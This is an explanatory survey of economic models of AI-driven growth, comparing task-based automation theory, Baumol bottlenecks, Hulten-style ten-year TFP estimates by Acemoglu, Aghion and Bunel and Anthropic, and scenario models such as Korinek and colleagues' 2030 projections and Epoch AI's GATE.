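*Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, by Aghion, Jones and Jones, models output as a product of tasks, each raised to a fixed exponent. Labour does a task until someone automates it, and capital does it from then on. Grouping the tasks gives the Cobb-Douglas formula for capital and labour, where α is the combined share of the automated tasks. Long-run growth in output per worker equals the growth rate of A divided by (1−α), so automation increases it by raising α. If A grows 1% a year, long-run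 growth is 1.5% with a third of tasks automated, 2% with half and 10% with nine tenths.

If this were right, growth and capital's share of income should have risen steadily since the invention of the spinning jenny. In the United States, both were fairly stable for most of the twentieth century. Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo explained this stability by proposing that people invent new tasks about as fast as machines take over old ones. Aghion and colleagues instead proposed that the elasticity of substitution between tasks is below one.

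### Elasticities below one

The table uses the CES formula with two equally weighted inputs, X for machine work and Z for human work. Both start at 1, and the table shows output as X grows while Z stays at 1. The last column gives the share of spending that goes to machine work, which starts at 50%.

| Elasticity σ | Output, X up 100-fold | Output, X up 10,000-fold | Output, X unlimited | Spending on X after 100-fold rise |
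|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 | 1% |
| 0.8 | 5.3 | 11 | 16 | 24% |
| 0.9 | 7.5 | 32 | 512 | 37% |
| 1 | 10 | 100 | no limit | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 2,550 | no limit | 91% |

If the 100-fold rise took 20 years, output would grow 3.5% a year at an elasticity of 0.5, 12% at 1 and 19% at 2. Elasticities of 0.8 and 0.9 give similar output at first, but output can eventually reach 16 times its initial level at 0.8 and 512 times at 0.9, so a small error in the elasticity matters more the further ahead the forecast goes. Measured elasticities between capital and labour tend to be below one, and Erdil and Besiroglu cite a range of 0.45 to 0.87.

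William Baumol described this mechanism, now called Baumol's cost disease, in 1967. When an industry's productivity rises quickly, its product gets cheaper, and if customers do not buy much more of it, a growing share of spending goes to work that improves slowly. The growth of the whole economy then falls towards the growth rate of that work. If the machines' input grows 30% a year and the people's grows 2%, output grows 15% every year with an elasticity of one. With an elasticity of 0.5, it grows 14% in the first year, 7% in the sixth and less than 4% in the eleventh.

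Aghion and colleagues put this effect into a model of automation. Machines do a fraction b of all tasks and people do the others, which gives

Y = A × [b^(1−ρ) K^ρ + (1−b)^(1−ρ) L^ρ]^(1/ρ), with ρ = (σ − 1)/σ, which is below zero when σ is below one

The ratio of capital's income to labour's is then

(b/(1−b))^(1−ρ) × (K/L)^ρ

More automation raises capital's share of income, and more capital per worker lowers it, because machine work gets cheaper. With an elasticity of 0.5, half of tasks automated and two units of capital per unit of labour, capital receives a third of income. If capital per worker then doubles with no further automation, capital's share falls to a fifth. Automation would have to spread to 59% of tasks to keep the share at a third.

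Automation can continue for centuries without driving workers' share of income towards zero. In one simulation by Aghion and colleagues, machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year. People's share of the tasks shrinks towards zero, but workers still receive about two thirds of income, and growth settles at a steady rate. With an elasticity of 0.5, automating 1% of the remaining tasks each year is enough for growth of about 2%.

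The simulation requires that automation be the only kind of technical progress and that it not run too far ahead of investment, because otherwise capital's share of income goes to 100%. In a second simulation, existing machines also get better, and automation proceeds at just the pace that holds capital's share constant. Growth then speeds up every year, so stable income shares are weak evidence that growth will stay stable.

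When machines do all the tasks, the bottleneck disappears. Output becomes A × K, and any continuing rise in A makes growth accelerate. With an elasticity below one, automating 99% of tasks leads to a completely different long-run growth rate from automating 100%. Tasks that hold back the rest are called "weak links", and in *Past Automation and Future AI* (Jones and Tonetti, 2026), they limit the growth explosion.

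### Steps that depend on their neighbours

In all of these models, an employer decides separately whether to automate each task. *Chaining Tasks, Redefining Work* (Demirer, Horton and colleagues, 2026) instead models production as a fixed sequence of necessary steps. AI can do several consecutive steps as a "chain", and a person checks only the result of the last one.

Giving AI a step that a person does better can save time if AI already does the next step. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a data scientist needs 20 minutes to run an analysis by hand and 30 minutes to check any piece of AI work. If the analysis were the only task, doing it by hand would be faster. But AI already drafts the report that follows, and the person has to check that anyway. If the draft succeeds 90% of the time and the person orders a new one after each failure, checking takes 33 minutes on average, and the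 analysis brings the total to 53. If AI does both steps, one check covers them both, so even with a success rate of only 75% the average total falls to 40 minutes.

Computers then don't do exactly the jobs where people's advantage is smallest, so no single border like Hanson's b separates their work from people's. Progress also becomes uneven, because better AI may change little until it is reliable enough for longer chains, when several steps are automated at once. Demirer and colleagues found signs of this in two datasets, one on the tasks that make up occupations and one on documented business processes. In both, the steps AI carried out came in consecutive runs far more often than chance would predict. Where the steps suited to AI were scattered through the work, firms used AI for fewer of them.

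Demirer and colleagues show that, under some further assumptions, firms of this kind add up to a CES production function, so the economy-wide formula can still hold. But a forecaster who raises b smoothly from year to year will probably get the timing wrong.

### Five conditions for double-digit growth

Moll and Imas accept that growth theory permits an explosion. They show that a souped-up version of Solow's model produces one with ordinary-looking parameter values. Their argument is about the next 10 to 15 years, in which they think double-digit growth would require all of the following:

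1. Automation is fast and covers the whole economy.
2. People go on spending heavily on what machines produce, instead of shifting to things that still need human work or scarce physical inputs.
3. Someone buys the extra output, and firms invest to produce it.
4. AI-driven cyber incidents do not destroy economic value.
5. AI automates research, so that technology improves explosively.

AI would have to automate work very quickly to produce extreme growth. Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) explain in *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* that in Anthropic's extreme scenario, with 15% growth, AI performs almost half of today's cognitive work by 2030.

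The spending condition is Baumol's effect again. Moll and Imas mention "messy" jobs and "relational" goods as work that people may keep. Trammell and Korinek suggest childcare, sport, the arts, religious services and the oversight of AI. Hanson gave human-only services a fixed product share, so they lowered growth but left it steady. With an elasticity below one, their share would rise as everything else got cheaper, and growth would keep slowing. Of the five conditions, this is the strongest argument against a long boom, because it can limit growth even if AI's abilities keep improving.

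Workers who lose their jobs spend less, which weakens demand. An essay in Imas's newsletter, *Can advanced AI lead to negative economic growth?*, models this effect and concludes that output probably would not shrink, because the necessary assumptions are too extreme. Under milder assumptions, lost wages can still push growth towards the low end of current forecasts. Policy can offset some of that, so weak demand is a less permanent obstacle than work that machines cannot do.

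Cyber incidents would have to do new damage worth more than 5% of GDP every year to keep growth below 10% in an economy that would otherwise grow 15% a year.

Automating research does not look necessary for double-digit growth, since Hanson's main model and Erdil and Besiroglu's both produce it without automated research. It does not look sufficient either. Trammell and Korinek consider an economy in which AI does all the research but production still needs people. With the usual estimate of how quickly ideas get harder to find, and population growth of 1% a year, automating research raises the long-run growth of technology from 0.33% to 0.5% a year.

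They do expect a burst of faster progress first. They calculate that if software were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly the number of human researchers. That capacity has been doubling every ten months. Returns to research also appear to be much higher in chips and software than in the economy as a whole. If those returns held up, research alone could cause explosive growth.

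The conditions for double-digit growth are not independent, so multiplying their probabilities can make it look too unlikely. Five independent conditions with an 80% chance each would all hold only 33% of the time, but AI that could automate most jobs quickly could probably do research too. A condition that is not needed should be left out of the product. Moll has also staked $40,000 on a related claim. According to the *Bet on Explosive AI-Driven Growth* (2026), his side wins unless US real GDP per person grows at least 15% in a single year by the end of 2033. At the agreed odds of four to one, his side breaks even if the chance of such growth is 20%.

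### Labour that investment can produce

The main reply to the bottleneck argument is that AI would turn labour into something that investment can produce. Today, as Trammell and Korinek put it, capital accumulates with output and labour does not, so labour becomes the scarce input. If machines can replace workers completely, the production function becomes

Y = A × K + B × L

where A is the number of new machines that one machine can build in a year and B is the output of a human worker. Suppose each machine produces enough in a year to build half of another, people save 40% of output and machines never wear out. The stock of machines then grows by at least 20% a year, with no technical progress at all, and labour's share of income falls towards zero. If A rises as well, growth accelerates.

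Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, gives a historical argument for taking explosive growth seriously. World growth sped up greatly over the last 10,000 years, which he explains by the ability of labour, capital and technology to all accumulate. More output supported more people, who had more ideas and produced more output. This link broke with the demographic transition, when population stopped rising with income, but AI workers could restore it.

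Returns to scale determine how little it takes to restart this acceleration. Erdil and Besiroglu use an estimate that 1% more research input eventually raises productivity by 0.32%. On that estimate, if AI can do both production and research, growth accelerates without limit when the exponents on the inputs that investment can produce add up to more than 0.68. In Hanson's example they add up to 0.77, so diminishing returns would no longer keep growth steady if machines also did the research.

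But accumulation removes the bottleneck only for tasks that machines can do. If people remain essential for some tasks and the elasticity is below one, any number of extra machines only brings output closer to a ceiling. Erdil and Besiroglu answer that the ceiling may be very high. If people are left with a fraction f of tasks and machine work on all the others is unlimited, output rises by a factor of

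(1/f)^(1/(1−σ))

With an elasticity of 0.5, output quadruples if people keep half of the tasks and rises 100-fold if they keep a tenth. The ceiling for half of the tasks is 4 here, rather than 2 as in the earlier table, because displaced workers move to the remaining tasks, which then get twice as much labour. Even with no substitution between tasks, concentrating all workers on a tenth of the tasks would raise output tenfold.

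The 100-fold figure needs several qualifications, some of which Erdil and Besiroglu make. It assumes unlimited machine work, which is never available. With 100 times as much work as before on each automated task, output would rise 53-fold, and with ten times as much, only tenfold. Nobody has a good estimate of f. The calculation also assumes that every displaced worker can do one of the remaining tasks, but in Korinek and colleagues' extreme scenario, nearly one in five cognitive workers is unemployed.

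Timing matters at least as much. A 100-fold rise means growth of 16.6% a year if it takes 30 years, but 4.7% if it takes a century. Simulations that include bottlenecks can still show very fast growth if automation is quick. Using an elasticity of about 0.6 in GATE, Epoch AI found that growth could pass 20% a year when AI had automated only 30% of tasks.

A further objection is that AI workers are not consumers. When population doubles, output can double without anyone consuming more, but when only the number of AI workers doubles, the same people have to consume twice as much, which may be harder without new products. Erdil and Besiroglu partly accept this, but point out that most people live far below the standard of the richest in their own country. If resources allowed, closing that gap would multiply GDP without new technology.

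The two sides are also talking about different dates. Erdil and Besiroglu give about even odds of widespread automation and explosive growth by the end of this century, while Moll and Imas decline to argue about 2080 or 2100. The two positions are compatible if the essential tasks take decades to automate.

The tasks that people keep may not be essential to growth. In *We Won't be Missed*, Restrepo distinguishes bottleneck work, without which growth stalls, from supplementary work, which the economy does not need in order to grow. In his model, the economy automates all bottleneck work as computing power expands. People may keep some supplementary work, but this does not slow growth, and output grows with computing power. Childcare and live music would then limit growth only if people spent a rising share of their budgets on them as everything else got cheaper.

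## Calculating a ten-year gain from task-level figures

For horizons of about ten years, many forecasters multiply a few figures about tasks instead of simulating the whole economy: how much work AI can do, how much of that work firms will find worth giving to AI, and how much doing so saves. This shortcut relies on a theorem that Charles Hulten published in 1978. It is convenient because the forecaster does not need to know the elasticity of substitution.

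### Hulten's theorem

According to Hulten's theorem, when one part of the economy becomes more productive, TFP rises by that part's productivity gain times its share of GDP. Suppose a task accounts for 5% of all costs and becomes 10% cheaper. The economy can then produce the same output with 0.5% fewer resources, so TFP rises by about 0.5%.

Firms will respond by using more of the cheaper task and moving workers and machines between uses. In competitive markets, though, an hour of work is worth about the same in every use before the change, so moving a few hours adds almost nothing to output. If the change is small, the gain depends only on the size of the task and the size of the saving.

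Acemoglu (2025), in *The simple macroeconomics of AI*, applied the theorem to AI. Splitting each of the two quantities in two gives

TFP gain = share of GDP in exposed tasks × share of those profitable to hand to AI × average saving in labour cost × labour share of those tasks

The last term is there because AI saves labour but not offices or equipment. If labour is 53.5% of a task's cost, a 27% saving on labour makes the whole task 14.4% cheaper.

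### Two answers from one formula

With Acemoglu's inputs, $20 of every $100 of GDP is in exposed tasks. AI is worth using for $4.60 of that, of which $2.46 is labour cost, and saving 27% of the labour cost frees 66 cents. TFP therefore rises 0.66% over ten years. (The 2024 draft had a labour share of 57% and a total of 0.71%, a figure that still circulates.)

Aghion and Bunel (2024), in *AI and Growth*, put other numbers into the same formula. Of $60 of exposed tasks, $30 is profitable, and $17.10 of that is labour cost. Saving 40% of the labour cost frees $6.84, so TFP rises 6.8% over ten years, or 0.68 percentage points a year. Two months earlier, Marginal Revolution's *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), a blog post on Acemoglu's draft, called a gain of 0.71 points a year plausible and pointed out that Acemoglu's 0.71% was for the whole decade.

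The MIT Stone Center lists the two papers' inputs side by side. The last two columns of the table below show how each total changes when one input is replaced with the other paper's.

| Input | Acemoglu | Aghion and Bunel | Ratio | 0.66% becomes | 6.8% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Exposed share of GDP | 20% | 60% | 3.0 | 2.0% | 2.3% |
| Profitable share | 23% | 50% | 2.2 | 1.4% | 3.1% |
| Saving in labour cost | 27% | 40% | 1.5 | 1.0% | 4.6% |
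| Labour share | 53.5% | 57% | 1.07 | 0.7% | 6.4% |

Exposure explains 47% of the gap, profitability 33%, the cost saving 17% and the labour share 3%, measured on a logarithmic scale because the factors are multiplied together.

Aghion and Bunel also give a range, from 0.07 to 1.24 points a year. They calculated the two ends by setting every input to its lowest value and then to its highest, so the range is not a statistical margin of error. The low end is essentially Acemoglu's estimate.

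### Where the inputs come from

The 20% exposure figure comes from a 2023 study by Eloundou and colleagues, some of them at OpenAI. They had people and GPT-4 rate the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, and counted a task as exposed if a language model could greatly reduce the time it takes. Gmyrek and colleagues, in another task-based study, found 18.5% in advanced countries. Pizzinelli and colleagues rated the abilities that work requires instead of the tasks, and got about 60% for the United States and 68% for the United Kingdom. Aghion and Bunel used the 60%, but because it is a share of tasks, they had to assume that the share of GDP is similar.

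Exposure is the least certain of the four inputs because it depends heavily on how it is defined. The Penn Wharton Budget Model also started from the Eloundou ratings, but found 40% of labour income exposed, almost twice Acemoglu's figure. A broader definition probably also includes work where AI saves less time. If so, multiplying a 60% exposure rate by a 40% saving measured on tasks that suit AI well would overstate the gain.

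Acemoglu took the profitable share from a study by Svanberg and colleagues of computer vision, software that interprets images. They found that, at current costs, US firms would gain by adopting it for 23% of the tasks it could do. Acemoglu applied this figure to AI in general for the whole decade. Aghion and Bunel object that a figure for vision may not hold for language, and that keeping it at 23% implies AI will get no cheaper to use in ten years. Svanberg and colleagues project that the share would reach about 80% after ten years if costs halved every year, and about 50% if they fell 22% a year, which was one estimate of the decline in computing costs. Aghion and Bunel use the 50% figure in their own calculation.

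Recent evidence favours a higher figure than 23%. Gundlach and colleagues found that the cost of reaching a given test score fell by a factor of five to ten each year, which is faster than even the halving scenario. But the price of the AI is only part of the cost of using it. Adhikari (2026), in *The AI Productivity Gap*, gives the example of a paralegal paid $40 an hour, for whom AI shortens a 20-minute drafting task by five minutes. The time saved is worth $3.33, and a few minutes of setup and checking would cancel it even if the AI were free.

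Acemoglu estimated the cost saving by averaging the results of two workplace experiments. In Noy and Zhang's, professionals using ChatGPT finished writing tasks in 40% less time. In Brynjolfsson and colleagues', customer service agents with an AI assistant became 14% more productive. Acemoglu left out a third experiment, by Peng and colleagues, in which programmers took 55.8% less time, because its task was too narrow. Aghion and Bunel included it. They also replaced the 14% with 25%, the level the customer service agents reached after a few months. The average of their three figures is about 40%.

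The experiments are the firmest evidence in the calculation, since they compare people with and without AI. It is less clear whether a few kinds of office work can represent a fifth of the economy, let alone three fifths. Using the 25% figure is reasonable because people take time to learn a new tool. Anthropic's *Economic Index March 2026 report* (2026) found that more experienced users of its model Claude attempted more valuable tasks and were more likely to succeed, although early adopters may also have been more skilled to begin with.

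The two labour shares differ only because Aghion and Bunel found no more precise figure and kept the one in Acemoglu's draft. The difference hardly affects the result.

According to Cunningham, an IMF estimate for Europe reused the exposure rate as well as the 23% and the 27%, and the Penn Wharton Budget Model reused the 23%. If the 23%, which is a computer vision figure, is wrong for language models, at least three forecasts share the error.

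### Estimates from recorded AI use

Anthropic has tried to replace ratings and experiments with records of what people do with AI. The company sells Claude, so it has a commercial interest in the answer, and most of the figures came from Claude.

Anthropic's *Estimating productivity gains* used Claude to estimate how long the tasks in 100,000 conversations would have taken a professional without AI and how long they took the user with AI. The tasks would have taken about 90 minutes on average without AI, and AI saved about 80% of the time. The paper weighted each task's gain by its share of US wages, counted no gain for tasks missing from the sample, and assumed that the whole economy would adopt current models within ten years. It estimated that AI would add 1.8 percentage points a year to labour productivity growth, or about 1.1 points to TFP growth, which is 16 times Acemoglu's figure.

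The time saved per task explains only part of the gap, though Adhikari attributes all of it to this. An 80% saving is a fivefold speedup. Anthropic added up the natural logarithms of speedups, and the logarithm of 5 is 1.61, so a ten-year gain of 18% implies that the tasks cover about 11% of wages. Compared with Acemoglu's calculation, the narrower coverage divides the result by 1.8, the larger saving multiplies it by 3, using logarithms instead of percentages doubles it, and leaving out the profitability filter multiplies it by 4.3.

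People who use AI for a task presumably find it worthwhile, which is the argument for leaving out the filter. But their use doesn't show that everyone else who does the task would benefit too.

In its January 2026 Economic Index report, Anthropic (2026) repeated the exercise with a million conversations and a million records from its API, the interface through which businesses build Claude into their own software. It also made two corrections:

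| Labour productivity, extra points a year | Conversations | API |
|---|---|---|
| First estimate repeated | 1.8 | 1.8 |
| Reduced for tasks where Claude fails | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Reduced for failures and bottlenecks | 0.8 | 0.6 |

For the last row, the researchers assumed an elasticity of 0.5 between the tasks within each occupation. A teacher, for example, may plan lessons faster with AI but still spends the same hours in the classroom. With an elasticity of 1.5 and no reduction for failures, the gain would be 2.2 to 2.6 points.

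In the larger sample, the researchers counted only tasks that appeared in at least 200 conversations, a minimum they chose because it reproduced the earlier estimate of 1.8 points a year. The agreement between the two estimates is therefore not independent confirmation. Counting every task with at least 15 conversations would have given about 5 points a year, and the choice of minimum changes the result more than either correction does.

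The time estimates are also weak. Anthropic checked Claude's estimates against 1,000 software jobs with recorded completion times and found a rank correlation of 0.44, not far below the 0.50 for the developers' own forecasts. This tested only the time a person needs without AI, and only in software. Nobody checked the time with AI, and a chat log leaves out any time the user later spent checking or fixing the work. People also bring Claude the tasks they expect it to do well. Randomised trials have typically found smaller savings (Anthropic mentions 56%, 40%, 26%, 14% and some losses), and one on building complete software features found none. Better models probably explain some of the difference, but the usage data cannot show how much.

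Usage data are more informative about exposure because they show which tasks people give to AI. By January 2026, Anthropic had seen Claude used for at least a quarter of the tasks in 49% of jobs, up from 36% in earlier work. The newer figure combines all the reports so far, so it could not have fallen. Even so, such widespread use makes it hard to defend a 20% exposure rate as a limit for the next ten years, particularly as newer models have replaced those in the sample.

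### From TFP to GDP

These gains are all in TFP, except for Anthropic's figures, which are for labour productivity. Once investment has caught up, GDP rises by the TFP gain divided by labour's share of income, as in the OECD's forecast. With a labour share of 0.6, Acemoglu's 0.66% TFP gain becomes a 1.1% GDP gain.

MIT's *What do we know about the economics of AI?* reports Acemoglu's estimate that AI will raise GDP by 1.1 to 1.6% over ten years. For GDP to rise by 1.6%, the capital stock would have to grow by about 2.4%, faster than output. That could happen because automation moves work from people to equipment, which raises demand for capital. But the investment would take time, and households could not consume the part of the extra GDP that pays for it.

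Aghion and Bunel multiply 0.68 points of TFP growth by 1.5 to get about 1.0 point of labour productivity growth, which they compare with the gains from earlier technologies. In Europe, labour productivity growth was 1.3 points higher during the electricity boom of the 1920s than before the First World War. In the United States, it rose by 0.8 points during the computer boom that began in the mid-1990s. The task-based figure looks reasonable because it falls between the two, but the comparison assumes that AI resembles electricity or computers, and whether it does is much of what a forecaster wants to find out.

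### Large savings

Hulten's theorem is exact only for very small changes. For a task that accounts for 10% of costs, the next table compares the simple product with the full result from a CES production function, in which firms adjust how much of each task they use.

| Fall in the task's cost | Simple product | Elasticity 0.5 | Elasticity 1 | Elasticity 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1.0% | 1.0% | 1.1% | 1.1% |
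| 27% | 2.7% | 3.0% | 3.2% | 3.7% |
| 80% | 8.0% | 12% | 17% | 40% |
| 99% | 9.9% | 21% | 58% | 990% |

In the first row the elasticity barely matters, just as the theorem promises. In the last it decides everything.

Both published estimates are in the safe region. For elasticities between 0.5 and 1, the full calculation gives about 0.7% rather than Acemoglu's 0.66%, and about 8% rather than Aghion and Bunel's 6.8%. Anthropic's 80% saving is outside that region. Its researchers added up logarithms, which amounts to assuming an elasticity of one, and this is why their estimate fell by about half when they tried 0.5.

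The simple product also has an upper limit. If AI did all work and cost nothing, the first three inputs would each be 100%, and the TFP gain would equal the labour share, 53.5%. Over ten years, that is 4.4% a year, or about 6% with the added investment. In the models of full automation described earlier, the same event leads to explosive growth. This formula cannot produce double-digit growth with any inputs, so a low result from it is not evidence against such growth.

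### What the calculation leaves out

Acemoglu thinks even 0.66% may be too high, because the early experiments covered tasks that are easy to learn and where a good result is easy to recognise. In harder tasks, such as judgements that depend on a particular client or patient, AI has no clear measure of success to learn from. Allowing for this lowers the estimated ten-year gain to about 0.5%.

Usage data give this argument little support so far. Anthropic found that Claude succeeded at 70% of tasks that need less than a high-school education and at 66% of college-level ones. The speedup was larger for college-level tasks, at 12-fold against 9-fold for high-school-level ones. But years of schooling are a poor measure of what Acemoglu means by a hard task. Calming an angry customer takes no degree but has no right answer, whereas questions in tax law often have one even though the subject takes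 years to learn. Claude also graded its own success, and those grades are least reliable for tasks where success is hard to define.

The calculation also omits gains in work that machines already do. AI could improve factory control systems or fraud detection without replacing anyone. Acemoglu excluded these gains because the tasks suited to generative AI differ from those that robots and earlier software took over. Critics reply that the same underlying technology already runs robots and checks card payments, and that electricity and cheap steel raised growth largely by improving work that was already mechanised.

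Jones and Tonetti give a theoretical reason why a labour saving measured once, soon after adoption, may understate the ten-year gain. If automation is gradual, a firm switches a task to machines when machines and people cost the same, so the switch itself adds nothing to productivity. The gain comes afterwards, as the machines improve faster than people do, and the early measurement misses most of it. With Acemoglu's other inputs unchanged, raising the labour saving from 27% to 100% would lift the ten-year gain from 0.66% to 2.5%.

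Later AI models would also change the other inputs, since they can do more tasks and do them more cheaply. Acemoglu's figures describe the models of 2022 and 2023, and Aghion and Bunel rely on workplace experiments that are just as old. Anthropic likewise held AI's abilities constant for ten years, but said this was unlikely to hold and called the result an exercise rather than a prediction. Leaving out later models is the hardest omission to defend in a ten-year forecast, because AI's abilities had already changed within two years.

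AI may also create new tasks and products. Acemoglu agrees that these could matter more than savings on existing work, but MIT quotes him as saying that nobody yet knows what they will be. He also warns that some could be harmful. He extrapolated from studies of social media to calculate that manipulative uses of AI could add 2% to GDP while making people 0.72% worse off. His headline figure excludes new tasks, good or bad. The harm is a fair objection to using GDP as a measure of welfare, but it doesn't lower expected GDP growth.

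The task formula's largest omission over the long run is AI's effect on research. Baily, Byrne and colleagues (2025), in *Generative AI at the Crossroads*, distinguish inventions like the light bulb, which have only a level effect, from inventions like the microscope, which help people discover other things and so raise growth for longer. The task formula includes only the level effect. Acemoglu considers large scientific advances from AI unlikely within ten years. Aghion and Bunel leave research out because they cannot put a number on it. AI can propose millions of new materials, for example, but someone still has to test them in a laboratory. They see their estimate as a lower bound for that reason, though they add that a few dominant firms controlling data and computing power could keep out competitors and reduce the gains.

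Acemoglu may well be right about the effect of research over a few years. Korinek and colleagues find that, even in their most extreme scenario, faster innovation adds well under 1% to labour productivity by 2030. However, they leave out some of the feedback between research and automation, and call their estimate a likely lower bound.

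## Building and running growth scenarios

The task formula gives one total for a whole decade, without showing when the gain arrives, who receives it or what happens to the people whose work AI takes over. Forecasters study these questions with scenario models, which follow an economy year by year or month by month. They assume how AI's abilities and use will change over time, work out how many tasks that automates, and use the production function to calculate output in each period. They then repeat the calculation under other assumptions.

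Korinek and colleagues built a model of this kind for the US economy up to the start of 2030. The Anthropic Institute, part of the AI company Anthropic, published it in September 2026. Anthropic's commercial interest matters here too, but the paper gives the equations, so outsiders can check the results. Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* also lets visitors run the model with their own assumptions.

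### Choosing paths for AI

The model divides workers into two groups. Cognitive occupations (managerial, professional, sales and office jobs) employ 62.4% of US workers, and AI affects only their tasks. Everyone else's work, such as construction or cleaning, stays as it is. Five numbers describe AI in 2030:

| Input for 2030 | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| m, share of all human work that AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
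| d, share of that work people actually do with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| a, productivity gain from AI, in logarithms | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.80 |
| ψ, share of AI's work that needs no person | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| n, new human tasks for each automated one | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |

The share of work done with AI is m times d, which comes to 4%, 12% or 30%. A log gain of 0.30 means a task costs 26% less with AI, and a log gain of 0.80 means it costs 55% less.

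Both m and d rise along S-shaped curves. For m, the curve is

m(t) = 0.624 / (1 + e^(−κ(t − t*)))

The ceiling of 0.624 is all cognitive work, κ sets the speed, and t* is the date at which m reaches half of the ceiling. Korinek and colleagues put m at 14% in mid-2026, based on the tasks people used Claude for. They set d at 10% after looking at a Census Bureau survey in which 18% of firms used AI. The mid-2026 value and the chosen 2030 value together determine κ and t*. The gain per task follows a straight line. In the extreme scenario, this produces the following paths:

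| | Mid-2026 | Mid-2027 | Mid-2028 | Mid-2029 | Start of 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| m | 14% | 24% | 35% | 46% | 50% |
| d | 10% | 19% | 33% | 51% | 60% |
| Share of work done with AI (m × d) | 1.4% | 4.5% | 12% | 23% | 30% |
| a | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.75 | 0.80 |

The share of work done with AI grows about 20-fold in three and a half years, although m rises less than fourfold and d sixfold. All three scenarios start from the same m and d in mid-2026, and nearly all the difference between them appears after 2027, so data from 2026 cannot be used to tell which is most accurate. Only the starting values are based on measurements; the 2030 values are assumptions, though those for m span published ratings of what language models could do.

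### Running the production function

Output combines a great many separate pieces of work, such as the review of one contract:

Y = [Σ ωᵢ^(1/σ) × yᵢ^((σ−1)/σ)]^(σ/(σ−1)), with yᵢ = A × uᵢ × Lᵢ + vᵢ × Kᵢ

Here yᵢ is the amount of work i that gets done, ωᵢ is its initial share of spending, and σ is 0.5. Either a worker with productivity uᵢ or a machine with productivity vᵢ can do each piece, and employers choose whichever is cheaper. AI raises uᵢ where it helps a worker and vᵢ where it replaces one. A multiplies only the workers' part.

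For small changes, the rise in TFP is the familiar product of four inputs, with labour's share of income at 0.6:

- Modest: 0.2 × 0.2 × 0.30 × 0.6 = 0.7%
- Substantial: 0.3 × 0.4 × 0.45 × 0.6 = 3.2%
- Extreme: 0.5 × 0.6 × 0.80 × 0.6 = 14.4%

The full model gives 0.7%, 3.1% and 13.4%. The product overstates the largest gain because, with an elasticity of 0.5, the work that AI does not speed up becomes a bottleneck. The close match confirms the arithmetic but is no evidence for the inputs. The main results are:

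| Start of 2030 | No AI | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDP above the path without AI | – | 1.6% | 8.3% | 32.4% |
| GDP growth over the previous year | 2.0% | 2.4% | 5.4% | 15.4% |
| Labour share | 60.0% | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.8% | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
| Unemployment, cognitive workers | 2.9% | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |

GDP rises more than twice as much as TFP because automated tasks need machines. In the extreme scenario, the capital stock ends up 56% larger than it would be without AI.

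The growth rates are changes in logarithms, so 15.4% corresponds to an ordinary yearly rise of 16.6%. An economy growing at that rate doubles in four and a half years, which matches the doubling time Nolan reported. That rate applies only to the final year. Over the three and a half years from mid-2026, GDP in the extreme scenario rises 40%, or about 10% a year.

### Labour's share, wages and unemployment

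With σ at 0.5, the model's formula for the labour share is

labour share = 1 − [0.4 + 0.6 × ψ × m × d × (e^(−a/2) − n)] × √(r/r₀)

where r is the rental price of capital and r₀ is its level without AI. In the extreme scenario, machines take over 27% of workers' tasks (90% of 30%). If spending on those tasks did not change, labour's share of income would fall from 60% to 44%. But the tasks get cheaper, and with an elasticity below one, people spend less on them in total, so labour's share falls only to 49%. The demand for machines then makes capital about 16% dearer, which brings labour's share down to 45%.

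Almost all of the gain in GDP goes to owners of capital. Income from capital ends up 81% higher than without AI, while workers' total income is only 0.5% higher.

Unemployment rises because cognitive wages fall too slowly to keep everyone employed, and because displaced workers struggle to find other kinds of work. Each year, the cognitive wage moves halfway to the level at which employers would hire everyone available. Looking for a job in the other group of occupations is 17% as effective as looking in one's own in the modest scenario, and 4% as effective in the extreme one. Wages outside cognitive work rise to 34% above what they would be without AI, because the economy needs more of that work and AI does not make it easier.

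Economists disagree about how fast wages adjust, so Korinek and colleagues tried other speeds. If cognitive wages adjusted at once in the extreme scenario, they would end up 42% below their path without AI, but only 2.6% of cognitive workers would be unemployed. If wages closed just a tenth of the gap each year, wages would be 3% above that path and unemployment would be 24%. The 17.9% in the table therefore depends heavily on a parameter for which there is little evidence. The GDP result is less sensitive to it, varying only between 29% and 37%.

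### Making AI's progress part of the model

Korinek's earlier model with Donghyun Suh, from 2024, covers a longer horizon. It assumes a time until full automation and computes output and wages. In the scenario with 18% growth, wages fall by about 85%, according to *Forecasts of AI growth extended* (2025). Wages collapse once automation passes the threshold where labour is no longer scarce. People then earn only what machines earn for the same work, as in Hanson's model. In the 2026 model, wages do not collapse by 2030. Even in its extreme scenario, the average wage is 9.7% higher than without AI, because AI leaves all non-cognitive work to people.

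GATE, Epoch AI's model of the world economy, also computes how fast AI improves. In the technical paper, *GATE* (2025), an imaginary planner decides how to divide output between consumption, chips, research on chips and software, and other capital. More computing makes it possible to train larger models, which can do more tasks:

f = f₀ + (1 − f₀) × (log C − log C₀) / (log C₁ − log C₀)

Here f is the share of tasks that AI can do, and C is the number of calculations behind the most capable model, adjusted for better algorithms. The share starts to rise from its initial value, f₀, when C reaches C₀, and reaches 100% at C₁. As an invented example, suppose f₀ is 10%, C₀ is 10^28 and C₁ is 10^36. Each tenfold increase in C then automates about another 11% of all tasks, and AI can do 55% of them when C is 10^32.

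Computing that is not needed for training runs "digital workers", which do automated tasks just as people would. The production function is

Y = A × T^(1−α−μ) × K^α × F^μ

T combines all tasks, with an elasticity of substitution of about 0.6 between them, and F is a fixed input such as land. GATE holds A constant, so it includes no technical progress outside AI.

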